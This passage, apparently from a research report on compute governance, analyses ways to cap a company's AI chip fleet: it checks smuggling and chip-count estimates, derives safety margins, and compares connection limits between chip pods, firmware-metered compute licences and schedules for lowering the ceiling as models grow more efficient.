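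The combined interval is probably too narrow, because averaging the two methods narrows the range without adding evidence, and both methods use five of the same known cases. Separately, the methods give 180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e is not independent confirmation either, because it and Epoch AI's estimate from vendors both build on earlier work by CNAS. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, but the units are unclear, and the figure could refer to ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e or to Epoch AI's 466,000 physical chips.

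Trade data offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China's figure may be more complete because selling these chips is legal there, which gives importers less reason to hide them.

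At the average price in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. But not every server contains AI chips, and two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods that pass through a third country. Some of the shipments may also belong to cases that Epoch AI has already counted, so a regulator should not add the 180,000 to the 660,000.

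Counts from public documents are usually too low. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips".

### Testing a count against other evidence

A regulator can test a total by estimating it again from different evidence. ChinaTalk did this for all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad. In its count of the supply, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria added four parts:

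| Source of computing power | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million |

The 90 percent interval is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article on demand quotes the supply total as about 2.7 million. In that article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino arrived at almost the same number by estimating how much work China's AI systems do:

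1. Serving users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so China needs 431,000 H100e for this work.
3. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 percent of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, so the stock is 2.8 million.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because the 20 percent in the last step is largely a guess. At 10 percent the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. Corvino accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

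The last step also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 H100e already include idle chips. On average, only about 271,000 are running, with 237,000 serving users and 34,000 training. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's supply article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. This equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations. Both numbers are well below ChinaTalk's total, but the official figure may leave out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

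Comparing two estimates is a useful check only if they rely on separate evidence and are precise enough to reveal a discrepancy. This is easier for a single company that publishes its accounts. CoreWeave disclosed its number of GPUs and its power capacity for the end of 2024, but only its power capacity for 2025. Epoch AI used these figures and the likely mix of chips to estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's revenue of $5.1 billion. Epoch AI made a second estimate using the ratio of computing power to electricity at a large OpenAI data centre in Texas. The result was 734,000 H100e, 6 percent lower. Including chips awaiting installation raises the estimate of what CoreWeave owned to 852,000 H100e.

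Even this precision might not be enough in the worked example. If throttled chips draw as much power as H100s, the permitted fleet of 280,000 chips would use about 412 megawatts. Another 20,000 H100s would add 29 megawatts, or 7 percent, barely more than the 6 percent disagreement between Epoch AI's two estimates. An inspector could easily miss this increase in the power records, even though the extra chips would raise the fleet's total inference rate by 20 percent.

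### Calculating a safety margin

Because a count will usually miss something, the regulator should set the ceiling for declared chips below the real one. If *C* is the real ceiling and *U* is the highest combined rate of the chips that the count may have missed, the declared ceiling *D* should be

*D* = *C* − *U*

With *D* in place of *C*, the earlier formula allows (*D* − *L*) / *c* throttled chips. In the worked example, this gives:

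| Chips the count may have missed | Real fleet rate with no margin (H100e) | Declared ceiling (H100e) | Throttled chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 240,000 |
| 20,000 throttled chips | 105,000 | 95,000 | 220,000 |
| 20,000 legacy H100s | 120,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Both | 125,000 | 75,000 | 140,000 |

If inspectors miss 20,000 legacy H100s, a fleet that appears to comply is 20 percent over the ceiling, compared with 5 percent if they miss the same number of throttled chips. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their effort on legacy chips.

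Sometimes the regulator knows the likely error only as a percentage. If the real fleet rate could be higher than the declared rate by a fraction *e*, then *D*(1 + *e*) must not exceed *C*, so

*D* = *C* / (1 + *e*)

With *e* at 20 percent, the declared ceiling is about 83,000 H100e. This is higher than the 80,000 in the table because the possible error shrinks along with the declared fleet. If the count instead misses 20 percent of the real fleet, the declared ceiling is *C* × (1 − 0.20), or 80,000. A regulator has to know whether an estimate of missed chips is a percentage of the declared fleet or of the real fleet.

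Epoch AI's smuggling figures show how burdensome a cautious margin can be. The next table compares those figures with the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners without smuggling, then applies the same percentage error to the company in the worked example.

| Smuggling estimate (H100e) | Error (*e*) | Declared ceiling (H100e) | Throttled chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 26 percent | 79,000 | 158,000 |
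| 660,000 (median) | 59 percent | 63,000 | 92,000 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 143 percent | 41,000 | 5,000 |

If the regulator sets the margin at the median, the real fleet has an even chance of exceeding the ceiling. Setting it at the high end reduces that chance to about 5 percent but removes almost all of the allowance for new chips. The error should be much smaller for a company that admits inspectors, since the smuggling figures describe chips that buyers and sellers hid from official records.

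A margin cannot make up for a very poor count. With 40,000 declared legacy H100s and a ceiling of 100,000 H100e, the company would be allowed no throttled chips once *U* reached 60,000. If it might secretly control the million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for, the declared ceiling would be negative. The regulator would have to find those chips, or at least rule out that the company controls them, before it could rely on the ceiling.

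Detection limits can help the regulator choose *U*. If satellite surveys reliably find facilities of 10,000 H100e or more, the margin has to cover only smaller ones, and 20,000 H100e is enough for two facilities just below that size. But the regulator still has to judge how many of these smaller facilities the company could have, and the surveys don't show who controls a site.

The margin also penalises companies that have declared every chip. A regulator could reduce this penalty by offering a smaller margin to companies that accept more inspections. If inspectors can rule out 5,000 missed H100s, the company can have another 20,000 throttled chips, which gives it a reason to cooperate. The margin for legacy chips can also shrink over time if tracking keeps new chips out of the hidden stock. If chip lifetimes vary around an average of five years, only about half of the legacy chips would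 still be running after four years, so a margin of 20,000 H100e could fall to about 10,000.

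## Limiting connected chips or issuing compute allowances

A throttle combined with a count limit works only if the regulator finds nearly every chip, so some researchers have proposed designs that depend less on the number of chips. A connection limit restricts which chips can exchange data quickly. A metered allowance makes a chip stop after a set amount of computation unless a regulator authorises more. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on bandwidth or delay between chips and three include allowances. Only two would restrict a chip's speed or numerical precision.

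### Allow-lists and fixed sets

Aguirre proposes an allow-list in each chip's hardware. The chip could network only with chips on its list, or each pair of chips would need a governor's permission to communicate. Aguirre suggests such lists could also enforce a speed limit on a model, because they limit how many chips can work on it together.

Limiting connected chips works only if the allow-lists are short. In Erdil's simpler calculation, a single stream from Llama 3 70B is fastest on 26 H100s. An allow-list of eight chips would slow the stream by about a third, but a list of 26 or more would not slow it.

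*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit connections between chips. In a "fixed set", which Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024, the manufacturer assembles chips into a closed group, or pod. The chips exchange data quickly within the pod and very slowly with anything outside it, and they shut down if they detect an unauthorised change. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and will not connect to more than a set number, which a regulator can raise or lower. A fixed set is hard to maintain because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the operator has to replace them. An adjustable cap makes replacement easier, but an attacker could try to forge the instruction that raises it.

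In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest putting the limit in networking equipment instead, so that it could also apply to existing chips. Each pod of 128 H100s would have a physical switch with a fast setting and a slow one of 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch, and a metal enclosure could block hidden radio transmitters. The operator would need the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours, because loading a 405-billion-parameter model at the slow setting would take about 75 days.

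Scher and Thiergart want to prevent large training runs while leaving inference alone. They calculated how much data a pod must exchange with the outside when it works on Llama 3.1 405B:

| Activity | Data per second in one direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training across many pods | 131 GB |
| Training with methods that reduce communication | 13.1 MB |
| Inference, reading prompts only | 85 KB |
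| Inference, writing answers only | 17 KB |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB |

Training requires much more communication than inference because the pods must share corrections to all the model's parameters, while inference only has to send and receive text. The proposed limit would slow even the more communication-efficient kind of training by a factor of about 100, but every pod could still serve users at full speed.

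### What a connection limit bounds

If a company divides its H100s into pods of 128, each pod generates about 8,000 tokens per second at the throughput Scher and Thiergart use.

| Pods | Total H100e | Largest closely connected group | Output of all pods (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 chips | 8,000 |
| 781 | 100,000 | 128 chips | 6.2 million |
| 1,562 | 200,000 | 128 chips | 12.5 million |

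Doubling the number of pods doubles the fleet's output without any pod breaking the rule. Smaller pods would not change this as long as each could hold the model. Even very large models need few chips compared with the size of these fleets. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model.

A connection limit restricts the size of model that an operator can run efficiently. If the operator splits Llama 3.1 405B between two pods, each token has to cross the slow link between them as a list of 16,384 numbers. With 16-bit numbers, a link of 1 megabit per second can carry fewer than four tokens per second for all users combined. Any useful model must therefore fit in one pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest using much smaller pods to limit model size. The operator of a data centre with pods of four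 H100s could show that it was not running very large models, since at 16-bit precision even eight H100s lack the memory for Llama 3.1 405B.

The effect of a bandwidth limit depends heavily on the figure chosen. Ansari describes a proposal, stemming from a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, to limit communication outside a pod to 1 gigabyte per second. That is 8,000 times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest. The same split model could pass about 30,000 tokens per second over such a link, more than a pod can generate, so the limit would barely restrict the size of models in use.

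A tight connection limit also makes it harder to get around throttles that slow only prefill or only decode. To do so, an owner has to send key-value caches between chips, which is impractical between pods at 1 megabit per second. The regulator would also have to prevent owners from mixing chips with slowed prefill and chips with slowed decode in one pod.

### How far separate groups can cooperate

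Pods can still work on a common task by exchanging text, as AI agents already do with instructions and results. Suppose one pod sends another 100,000 tokens of notes at 1 megabit per second. The text takes 1.7 seconds to send. The cache for the same text in Llama 3.1 405B is about 52 gigabytes and would take almost five days to send, so the receiving pod would recompute it from the text. At Scher and Thiergart's throughput, that takes at least 2.5 seconds.

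Operators face a milder version of this choice when they spread inference across distant data centres. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) recommends rebuilding caches where that is cheaper than sending them. It finds that ordinary network capacity is enough for short conversations in models with compact caches, but recommends extra bandwidth for long contexts and groups of agents. A connection limit would probably hinder an operator most on long tasks that many agents share.

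When pods cooperate by text, their reading speed limits them more than the slow link does. The link can deliver about 59,000 tokens per second, but a pod that did nothing else could read only about 40,000, which is the combined output of five other pods. In a fleet of 781 pods, no pod could read everything the others write, so they would have to divide the work and exchange summaries. This should matter little when the parts of a task are independent, as when each pod searches different software for security flaws, but more when each step depends on what all the other pods have just found. Scher and Thiergart calculated only data rates, so how much ability a group loses by cooperating through text is still unknown.

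Text exchanged between pods also makes it harder to enforce Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on a single system. The limit includes work by any other models that influence an output, so 781 pods that exchange text can form one system of about 100,000 H100s. That is at the limit when counting 16-bit operations, but each pod's allow-list would still show only 128 chips.

Lowering the bandwidth further would not separate permitted text from forbidden text, because a pod sends answers to customers in the same form as notes to other pods. An inspector would need records of where the text goes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that could provide them. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a short digital fingerprint of everything that passes. An inspector can later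 choose fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Devices around individual pods could help reveal which pods work together. Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device would need physical monitoring to ensure that no cable bypasses it, and it would not help find undeclared data centres.

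### Metered allowances

The most detailed plan for allowances on existing chips comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Researchers call the method offline licensing, because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. It works as follows:

1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the regulator.
2. The regulator returns a digitally signed licence for that chip, for example for 10¹⁵ clock cycles.
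3. The chip checks the signature, its own number and whether it has used the licence before.
4. The chip adds the cycles to its meter, counts down as it runs and stops at zero until it receives another licence.

At 1,980 megahertz, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts just under six days.

If every usable chip has a meter and the regulator issues licences for a total of *A* operations in a period of *P* seconds, then

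average rate during the period ≤ *A* / *P*

The formula does not include the number of chips. In the worked example, the company's 40,000 legacy H100s have no meters and use 40,000 H100e of the ceiling. The regulator can issue allowances for the other 60,000 H100e, or about 1.04 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations per day. The table assumes that each new chip has a meter but no throttle and is as fast as an H100.

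| New chips | Daily allowance per chip (hours at full speed) | Average rate of the whole fleet (H100e) | Highest rate of the whole fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 24 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 240,000 | 6 | 100,000 | 280,000 |
| 1 million | 1.4 | 100,000 | 1.04 million |

Extra chips don't increase the day's total, but they let the company use it faster. With a million new chips, it could run at ten times the ceiling for almost an hour and a half and then rely on its legacy chips for the rest of the day. A regulator may accept this if its concern is the total amount of AI work, but it would have to shorten the period to prevent a sudden burst, such as a large cyberattack.

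Petrie's firmware design makes short periods difficult. The chip has to record each licence in memory that nobody can rewrite, so that owners can't use a licence twice, and Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. If a chip had 100 bits and used one per licence, each licence would have to cover about 18 days of a five-year life. The company with a million chips could then run at ten times the ceiling for about 26 hours. Petrie also describes an alternative in which the chip sends the regulator a new random number each time it needs authorisation. This design would not need the memory, but it would be more complex.

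The formula also assumes that a chip without a licence stops completely. According to Ansari, RAND described a version in which the chip continues at 1 percent of its performance, so a million unlicensed H100s would still add 10,000 H100e.

### Clock cycles and computation

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the design only had to switch chips on or off. Clock cycles are a poor measure of inference, because decode can run almost as fast at a lower clock speed. At the reduced speed in the H200 tests, a licence for a fixed number of cycles would last 2.5 times as long, so the owner would get about 2.5 times as many tokens from it. Large commercial services would probably gain less.

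A meter that counts arithmetic operations avoids this problem, though the regulator would still have to specify the bit length of those operations. It would also count only the work a chip does, whereas a cycle meter keeps counting while the chip waits for data.

### What the issuer has to know

Allowances have no effect on chips without meters. Petrie argues that a firmware update could add licensing to chips already in use, and that the H100 appears to have the necessary security features, including protection against reinstalling old firmware. Governments could require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips. But an owner who hides 20,000 H100s will not install it, so those chips still add 20,000 H100e to the fleet's total capacity.

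If new chips need licences, however, an undeclared one stops working when its allowance runs out, whereas an undeclared chip that is only throttled runs for its whole life. The owner of a smuggled chip would have to apply for licences under false pretences to keep it running. An inspector who finds that a chip is missing can stop its licences without finding the chip.

Licensing makes the fleet's limit depend less on the chip count and more on the issuer's records. If two offices each issued the full 60,000 H100e without comparing records, the fleet could average 160,000 H100e. If owners could copy a chip's identification number, one licence could run thousands of chips. Owners could also save licences for later. Petrie suggests that, before issuing a chip another licence, the regulator demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used the previous one.

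A fixed worldwide total would not require the issuer to know who uses each chip, but a ceiling on each company would. Each licence is for a specific chip, and the firm that applies for it may be a cloud company renting the chip to someone else. A company could also still obtain extra allowances through affiliates, so metering does not establish who controls a chip.

The regulator's signing key is a new weak point, because anyone who steals it can write unlimited licences for every chip that accepts it. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), which describes secure hardware for enforcing agreed rules on AI chips, similarly proposes that several parties set and update the rules together. More signatories make theft harder, but also make it easier for a dispute among them to stop everyone's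 chips. Ansari considers sovereignty the main obstacle to any system that can disable chips remotely, since many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that power.

### How ready the designs are

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and Ansari's 2026 review both assess these designs:

| Design | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ansari |
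|---|---|---|
| Connection limit in networking equipment | Under a year of research, medium resistance to tampering | Near-term, needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Connection limit inside the chip | Probably several years | Speculative |
| Licensing through firmware | Within a year, low resistance to tampering | Near-term if it builds on existing security features |
| Meter or off-switch inside the chip | Several years, high resistance to tampering | Requires research and development |

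The shorter estimates deserve some scepticism. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Scher and Thiergart for their figure on connection limits, but Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years in their detailed appendix. In 2024 Petrie thought firmware licensing might be ready within 12 months, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated licensing that could resist determined attackers as needing research.

Some companies already sell hardware that needs an operating licence (CNAS, 2024), and Intel can activate features on its server processors after sale (Al Ramiah et al.). However, those products did not have to withstand owners with physical access and a large budget.

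*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips. It spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each controlling an essential function, such as addition or data routing. Every circuit has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the chip receives a valid licence and falls with each operation. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of the H100. Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips, but it has not been tested in hardware against such an attack.

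### Comparison with a throttle and count limit

The next table compares the three approaches for the worked example. The new chips run at 0.25 H100e under throttles and at 1 H100e under the other two approaches.

| | Throttle and count limit | Connection limit | Metered allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | The fleet's highest rate at any moment | The largest group working closely on one model | Total computation in each period |
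| What it leaves free | Nothing in the rate, if the count is right | The number of groups | The rate during a burst |
| What the regulator must trust | The chip count and the measured speed of throttled chips | The network equipment or allow-lists, and the absence of hidden links | The meters, chip identities, issuing records and signing key |
| 20,000 undeclared new chips | Add 5,000 H100e | Add 20,000 H100e | Add nothing without licences |
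| 20,000 undeclared legacy H100s | Add 20,000 H100e | Add 20,000 H100e | Add 20,000 H100e |
| Worst failure of the mechanism | Owner removes every throttle, and the fleet reaches 280,000 H100e | Pods merge into one large cluster | Signing key leaks, and every new chip runs without limit |

A connection limit cannot replace a count limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training, where better distributed methods are making connection limits less effective. They recommend fixed sets only alongside a limit on total computation. A regulator might still want a connection limit to restrict the largest models.

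Compute allowances come much closer than throttles to replacing a limit on the number of chips, but they can fail more suddenly. A leaked key unlocks the whole metered fleet at once, while an owner who wants to defeat throttles has to do so chip by chip, or at least find a method that works on each chip model. If the regulator never limited the number of chips because allowances seemed to make that unnecessary, a company could have a million chips by the time a key leaked.

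The methods can also support each other. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests both fixed sets and offline licensing for exported chips. For a fleet ceiling, the most useful combination is probably to throttle new chips and license only a fixed number of them. In the worked example, the regulator would license 240,000 throttled chips and let each run continuously, so nobody could gain by changing the clock speed or saving allowances for a burst. Any other new chip would stop when its licence expired. If the signing key leaked, the licensed chips would still be throttled, and the declared fleet would stay at 100,000 H100e until the company added more chips. The regulator would still have to search for hidden legacy H100s.

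## Revising the limit as chips and models improve

A ceiling in FLOP/s or H100e limits how much a fleet can compute, whatever mechanism enforces it, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. If the ceiling stays at 100,000 H100e for several years, the company in the worked example can write more software or run more agents each year without adding a chip. A regulator who wants to hold useful work constant has to lower the ceiling over time, and needs an estimate of how fast to do so.

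### Why each operation accomplishes more

Developers keep training smaller models that match older, larger ones. Each time a company halves the size of its model, its fleet can do about twice as much work. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any size.

Lower precision also helps, because storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data a chip must read for every token. IFP points out that this works even on H100s and H200s, which can store 4-bit parameters although they calculate with 8-bit numbers. By Erdil's formula, a single user of the 8-billion-parameter model would receive about 820 tokens per second from an H100 instead of 410. A full batch would still produce 125,000 tokens per second, because arithmetic limits it. Chips with 4-bit arithmetic can raise that figure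 too. But shorter numbers mean larger rounding errors, so this source of growth will probably run out after another step or two.

Operators also raise utilisation by using idle parts of the chip. In chunked prefill, the chip starts processing the next users' prompts while decode waits for memory. Epoch AI modelled a 72-chip Blackwell system serving up to about 870 users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Under ideal conditions, prefill for that many users takes about 0.9 seconds and decode 1.3 seconds. Overlapping them reduces the total from 2.2 seconds to about 1.3, so the same chips produce roughly two thirds more output.

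Avoiding repeated work gives a larger gain. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran recorded coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. When the server could keep key-value caches only in the chips' own memory, 60 percent of prefill repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, and long coding sessions suit it well, so most services would probably gain less.

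A fleet running at 20 percent of its peak speed can perform at most five times as many operations by raising its utilisation. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how small a capable model can be, so over many years, growth in useful work per operation will depend mostly on improvements in the models.

### Why the fall in prices is the wrong measure

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI's Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

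This 13-fold annual fall in cost combines better models with cheaper hardware, so it doesn't measure how fast a ceiling in FLOP/s loosens. A cheaper chip lowers the price of an answer without changing the number of operations needed to produce it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves about 8.7, which still includes changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance and lose it as competitors catch up. Their data fit this explanation, with costs falling 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

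In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To limit the effect of profit margins, they then looked only at open models, which sell closer to cost because many companies can host them. After they also adjusted for the fall in hardware prices, the decline was about 3-fold a year. That figure already includes gains from smaller models, lower precision and better utilisation, so a regulator who multiplied it by separate estimates for any of them would count those gains twice.

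The figure of 3 is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with another study's 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware, but that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so the annual gain was only about 1.8-fold. Progress also varies with difficulty. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

### The yearly adjustment

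If useful work per operation grows by a factor *g* each year, the regulator can hold output constant by dividing the ceiling by *g* each year. Starting from a ceiling *C*, this gives

ceiling after *t* years = *C* / *g*^*t*

At *g* = 3, the ceiling of 100,000 H100e falls to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on *g*.

| Basis for *g* | *g* | Ceiling after one year (H100e) | Ceiling after two years (H100e) |
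|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency on fixed hardware | 1.8 | 56,000 | 31,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for models and software | 3 | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| Roodman and Bye's estimate, with chip prices removed | 8.7 | 11,000 | 1,300 |
| Roodman and Bye's estimate, unadjusted | 13 | 7,700 | 590 |

Errors in how fast the ceiling is lowered compound. If a regulator divided the ceiling by 13 each year while useful work per operation only tripled, useful output would fall by about 95 percent in two years. Halving the ceiling each year would be too little, and useful output would grow to 3.4 times its original level in three years.

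Even at *g* = 3, the 40,000 legacy H100s held by the company in the worked example would exceed the ceiling on their own after about ten months. After two years, the company could keep at most 11,000 legacy chips if it kept no throttled ones, or 44,000 throttled chips if it kept no legacy ones. Most of its hardware would become useless to it well before the end of a five-year life.

A throttle that the regulator can tighten would avoid some of this waste. If the company retired its legacy chips, it could keep all 240,000 throttled chips at about 0.046 H100e each, although they would do little work and the company would still pay for their space and network connections. Smaller metered allowances would lower the average rate similarly. Designers would have to build in either option from the start, along with protection against owners who try to reverse it.

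A government needs these cuts if it is concerned about the number of capable AI agents, but it may not need them if it is concerned about the balance of computing power between states, since both sides can use better models and the ratio between the two sides stays about the same.

To limit how much work of a given kind a company can do, the regulator has to assume the company will use the cheapest model that does it well. Newer models that use more computation tighten a fixed ceiling only for the work that needs them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because of larger models and longer reasoning, but a company can use those models for its hardest problems and cheaper ones for everything else.

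### How the unit can hide an increase

A new chip's H100e figure can also understate how much inference it can do. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 4-bit speeds of 9,000 trillion operations per second for the B200 and 13,500 trillion for the B300. Both chips perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the last row compares the newer chips' 4-bit speeds with the H100's 8-bit speed.

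| Measure | One B200 (H100e) | One B300 (H100e) | B300s allowed under 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 2.3 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
| TPP | 2.3 | 3.4 | 29,000 |
| Operations in the chip's fastest format | 4.5 | 6.8 | 15,000 |

TPP adjusts for bit length. The B200 is twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so its TPP is the same in both formats. The B300 is three times as fast, so its TPP is 50% higher in 4-bit. If a ceiling were set in 8-bit operations, a company with B300s could switch to 4-bit arithmetic and perform up to three times as many operations without changing its official total.

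The choice of format also changes comparisons between countries. IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 when counting 8-bit operations on Blackwell chips, and 49 times as much when counting 4-bit operations.

The increase is even larger by Epoch AI's index of inference capacity, which also counts memory and links between chips. Li introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Nexithon Technologies reports that the GB300, a B300 in linked groups of 72, has about 25 times the H100's capacity for running agents by this index, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. A ceiling of 100,000 H100e in 8-bit operations would therefore allow 40,000 GB300s, which could do as much agentic work as a million H100s. That tenfold increase is slightly more than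 two years of growth at *g* = 3. Chips with the same silicon in groups of eight have only about half the GB300's capacity, so the wiring between chips matters too.

Separating prefill from decode can likewise raise output without changing rated speed, as it did in the worked example when the throttle slowed only decode. The best arrangement depends on how quickly users need their answers. Nexithon Technologies cites tests in which TaiChi, a system for serving models, completed up to 40 percent more requests on time than the best systems that always combined the phases or always separated them.

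The regulator should therefore test delivered speed on chips grouped as operators use them, and repeat the tests as software improves. The new chip and the H100 should run equally well-tuned software, so that a software improvement that helps both equally leaves the chip's H100e rating unchanged. The regulator can then account for that improvement through *g* without counting it twice.

### Scheduled cuts or regular reviews

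A law could fix the reductions in advance, for example by dividing the ceiling by 3 every year. Companies could then plan their purchases, and officials would not have to win the same political argument each year. But nobody knows next year's *g*, and under a fixed schedule any error in the estimate would compound every year.

The alternative is to let an agency decide. Aguirre would make the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s "adjustable as appropriate" but gives no procedure for adjusting it. An agency could respond to new evidence, but might do so slowly. Aguirre notes that the EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. At *g* = 3, useful work per operation grows 47-fold in that time. An agency with existing powers could move faster, though even a one-year delay would let output triple. Companies would also lobby at every review, and officials sometimes loosen limits,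 as they did in the January 2026 export rule.

Combining a fixed schedule with agency discretion seems better than using either alone. The ceiling would fall on schedule unless the agency published evidence for a different rate, and the law would limit how far the agency could depart from the schedule. If the agency delayed, the scheduled reductions would still take effect.

To estimate *g* directly, the agency could keep a set of H100s and a set of tasks. Each year it would run the best available models and software on those chips and count how many tasks they completed per hour. Chip prices and profit margins would not affect the result. But the agency would need access to developers' unreleased models and would need to keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them.

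### Limits in tokens or capability

A regulator could instead limit output. Aguirre suggests that a meter on the chip might count tokens, so the regulator would not have to estimate how many operations each token takes. But a company under a token limit could switch to a larger model and get more from each token. Tokens are also an unstable measure of work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted AI prices fell by about half in a year, while the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

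Benchmarks of whole systems come closer to measuring useful work. AA-AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can run at once while meeting speed targets. This would help to rate chips, but because the sessions are recorded, the benchmark would probably miss the gain from a model that solves the same problem in fewer steps.

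Aguirre accepts that the amount of computation might eventually be a poor indicator of danger, in which case rules would have to depend on capability or risk. A capability test can determine which models a company may run, but not how many copies, so it cannot replace a limit on the fleet.

Capability scores are also an unreliable basis for calculating *g*. When Zhu excluded benchmarks that models might have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price trend changed by a factor of about 1.6. An error of that size in *g* would make the ceiling wrong by a factor of 2.7 after two years.

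### When the limit reaches small fleets

As the ceiling falls, the rule applies to more people each year. At *g* = 3, the ceiling in the worked example drops to 1,000 H100e after a little over four years. After seven and a half years it reaches 25 H100e, equivalent to one GB300 running agents by Epoch AI's index. Critics can reasonably object that a rule written for the largest AI companies would end up regulating small firms, universities and eventually individuals.

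Aguirre concedes much of this. He expects limits on computation to become "harder to maintain" over the next decade as hardware gets cheaper, and warns that the limits could eventually cover single GPUs. He cites a study that found the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI improved that fast, he writes, a limit on computation would not be useful "for very long". At that rate, his threshold for prohibition would have to fall from 10²⁰ FLOP/s to 10¹⁸, his threshold for oversight, within about five years. He argues that the limits would still provide valuable time.

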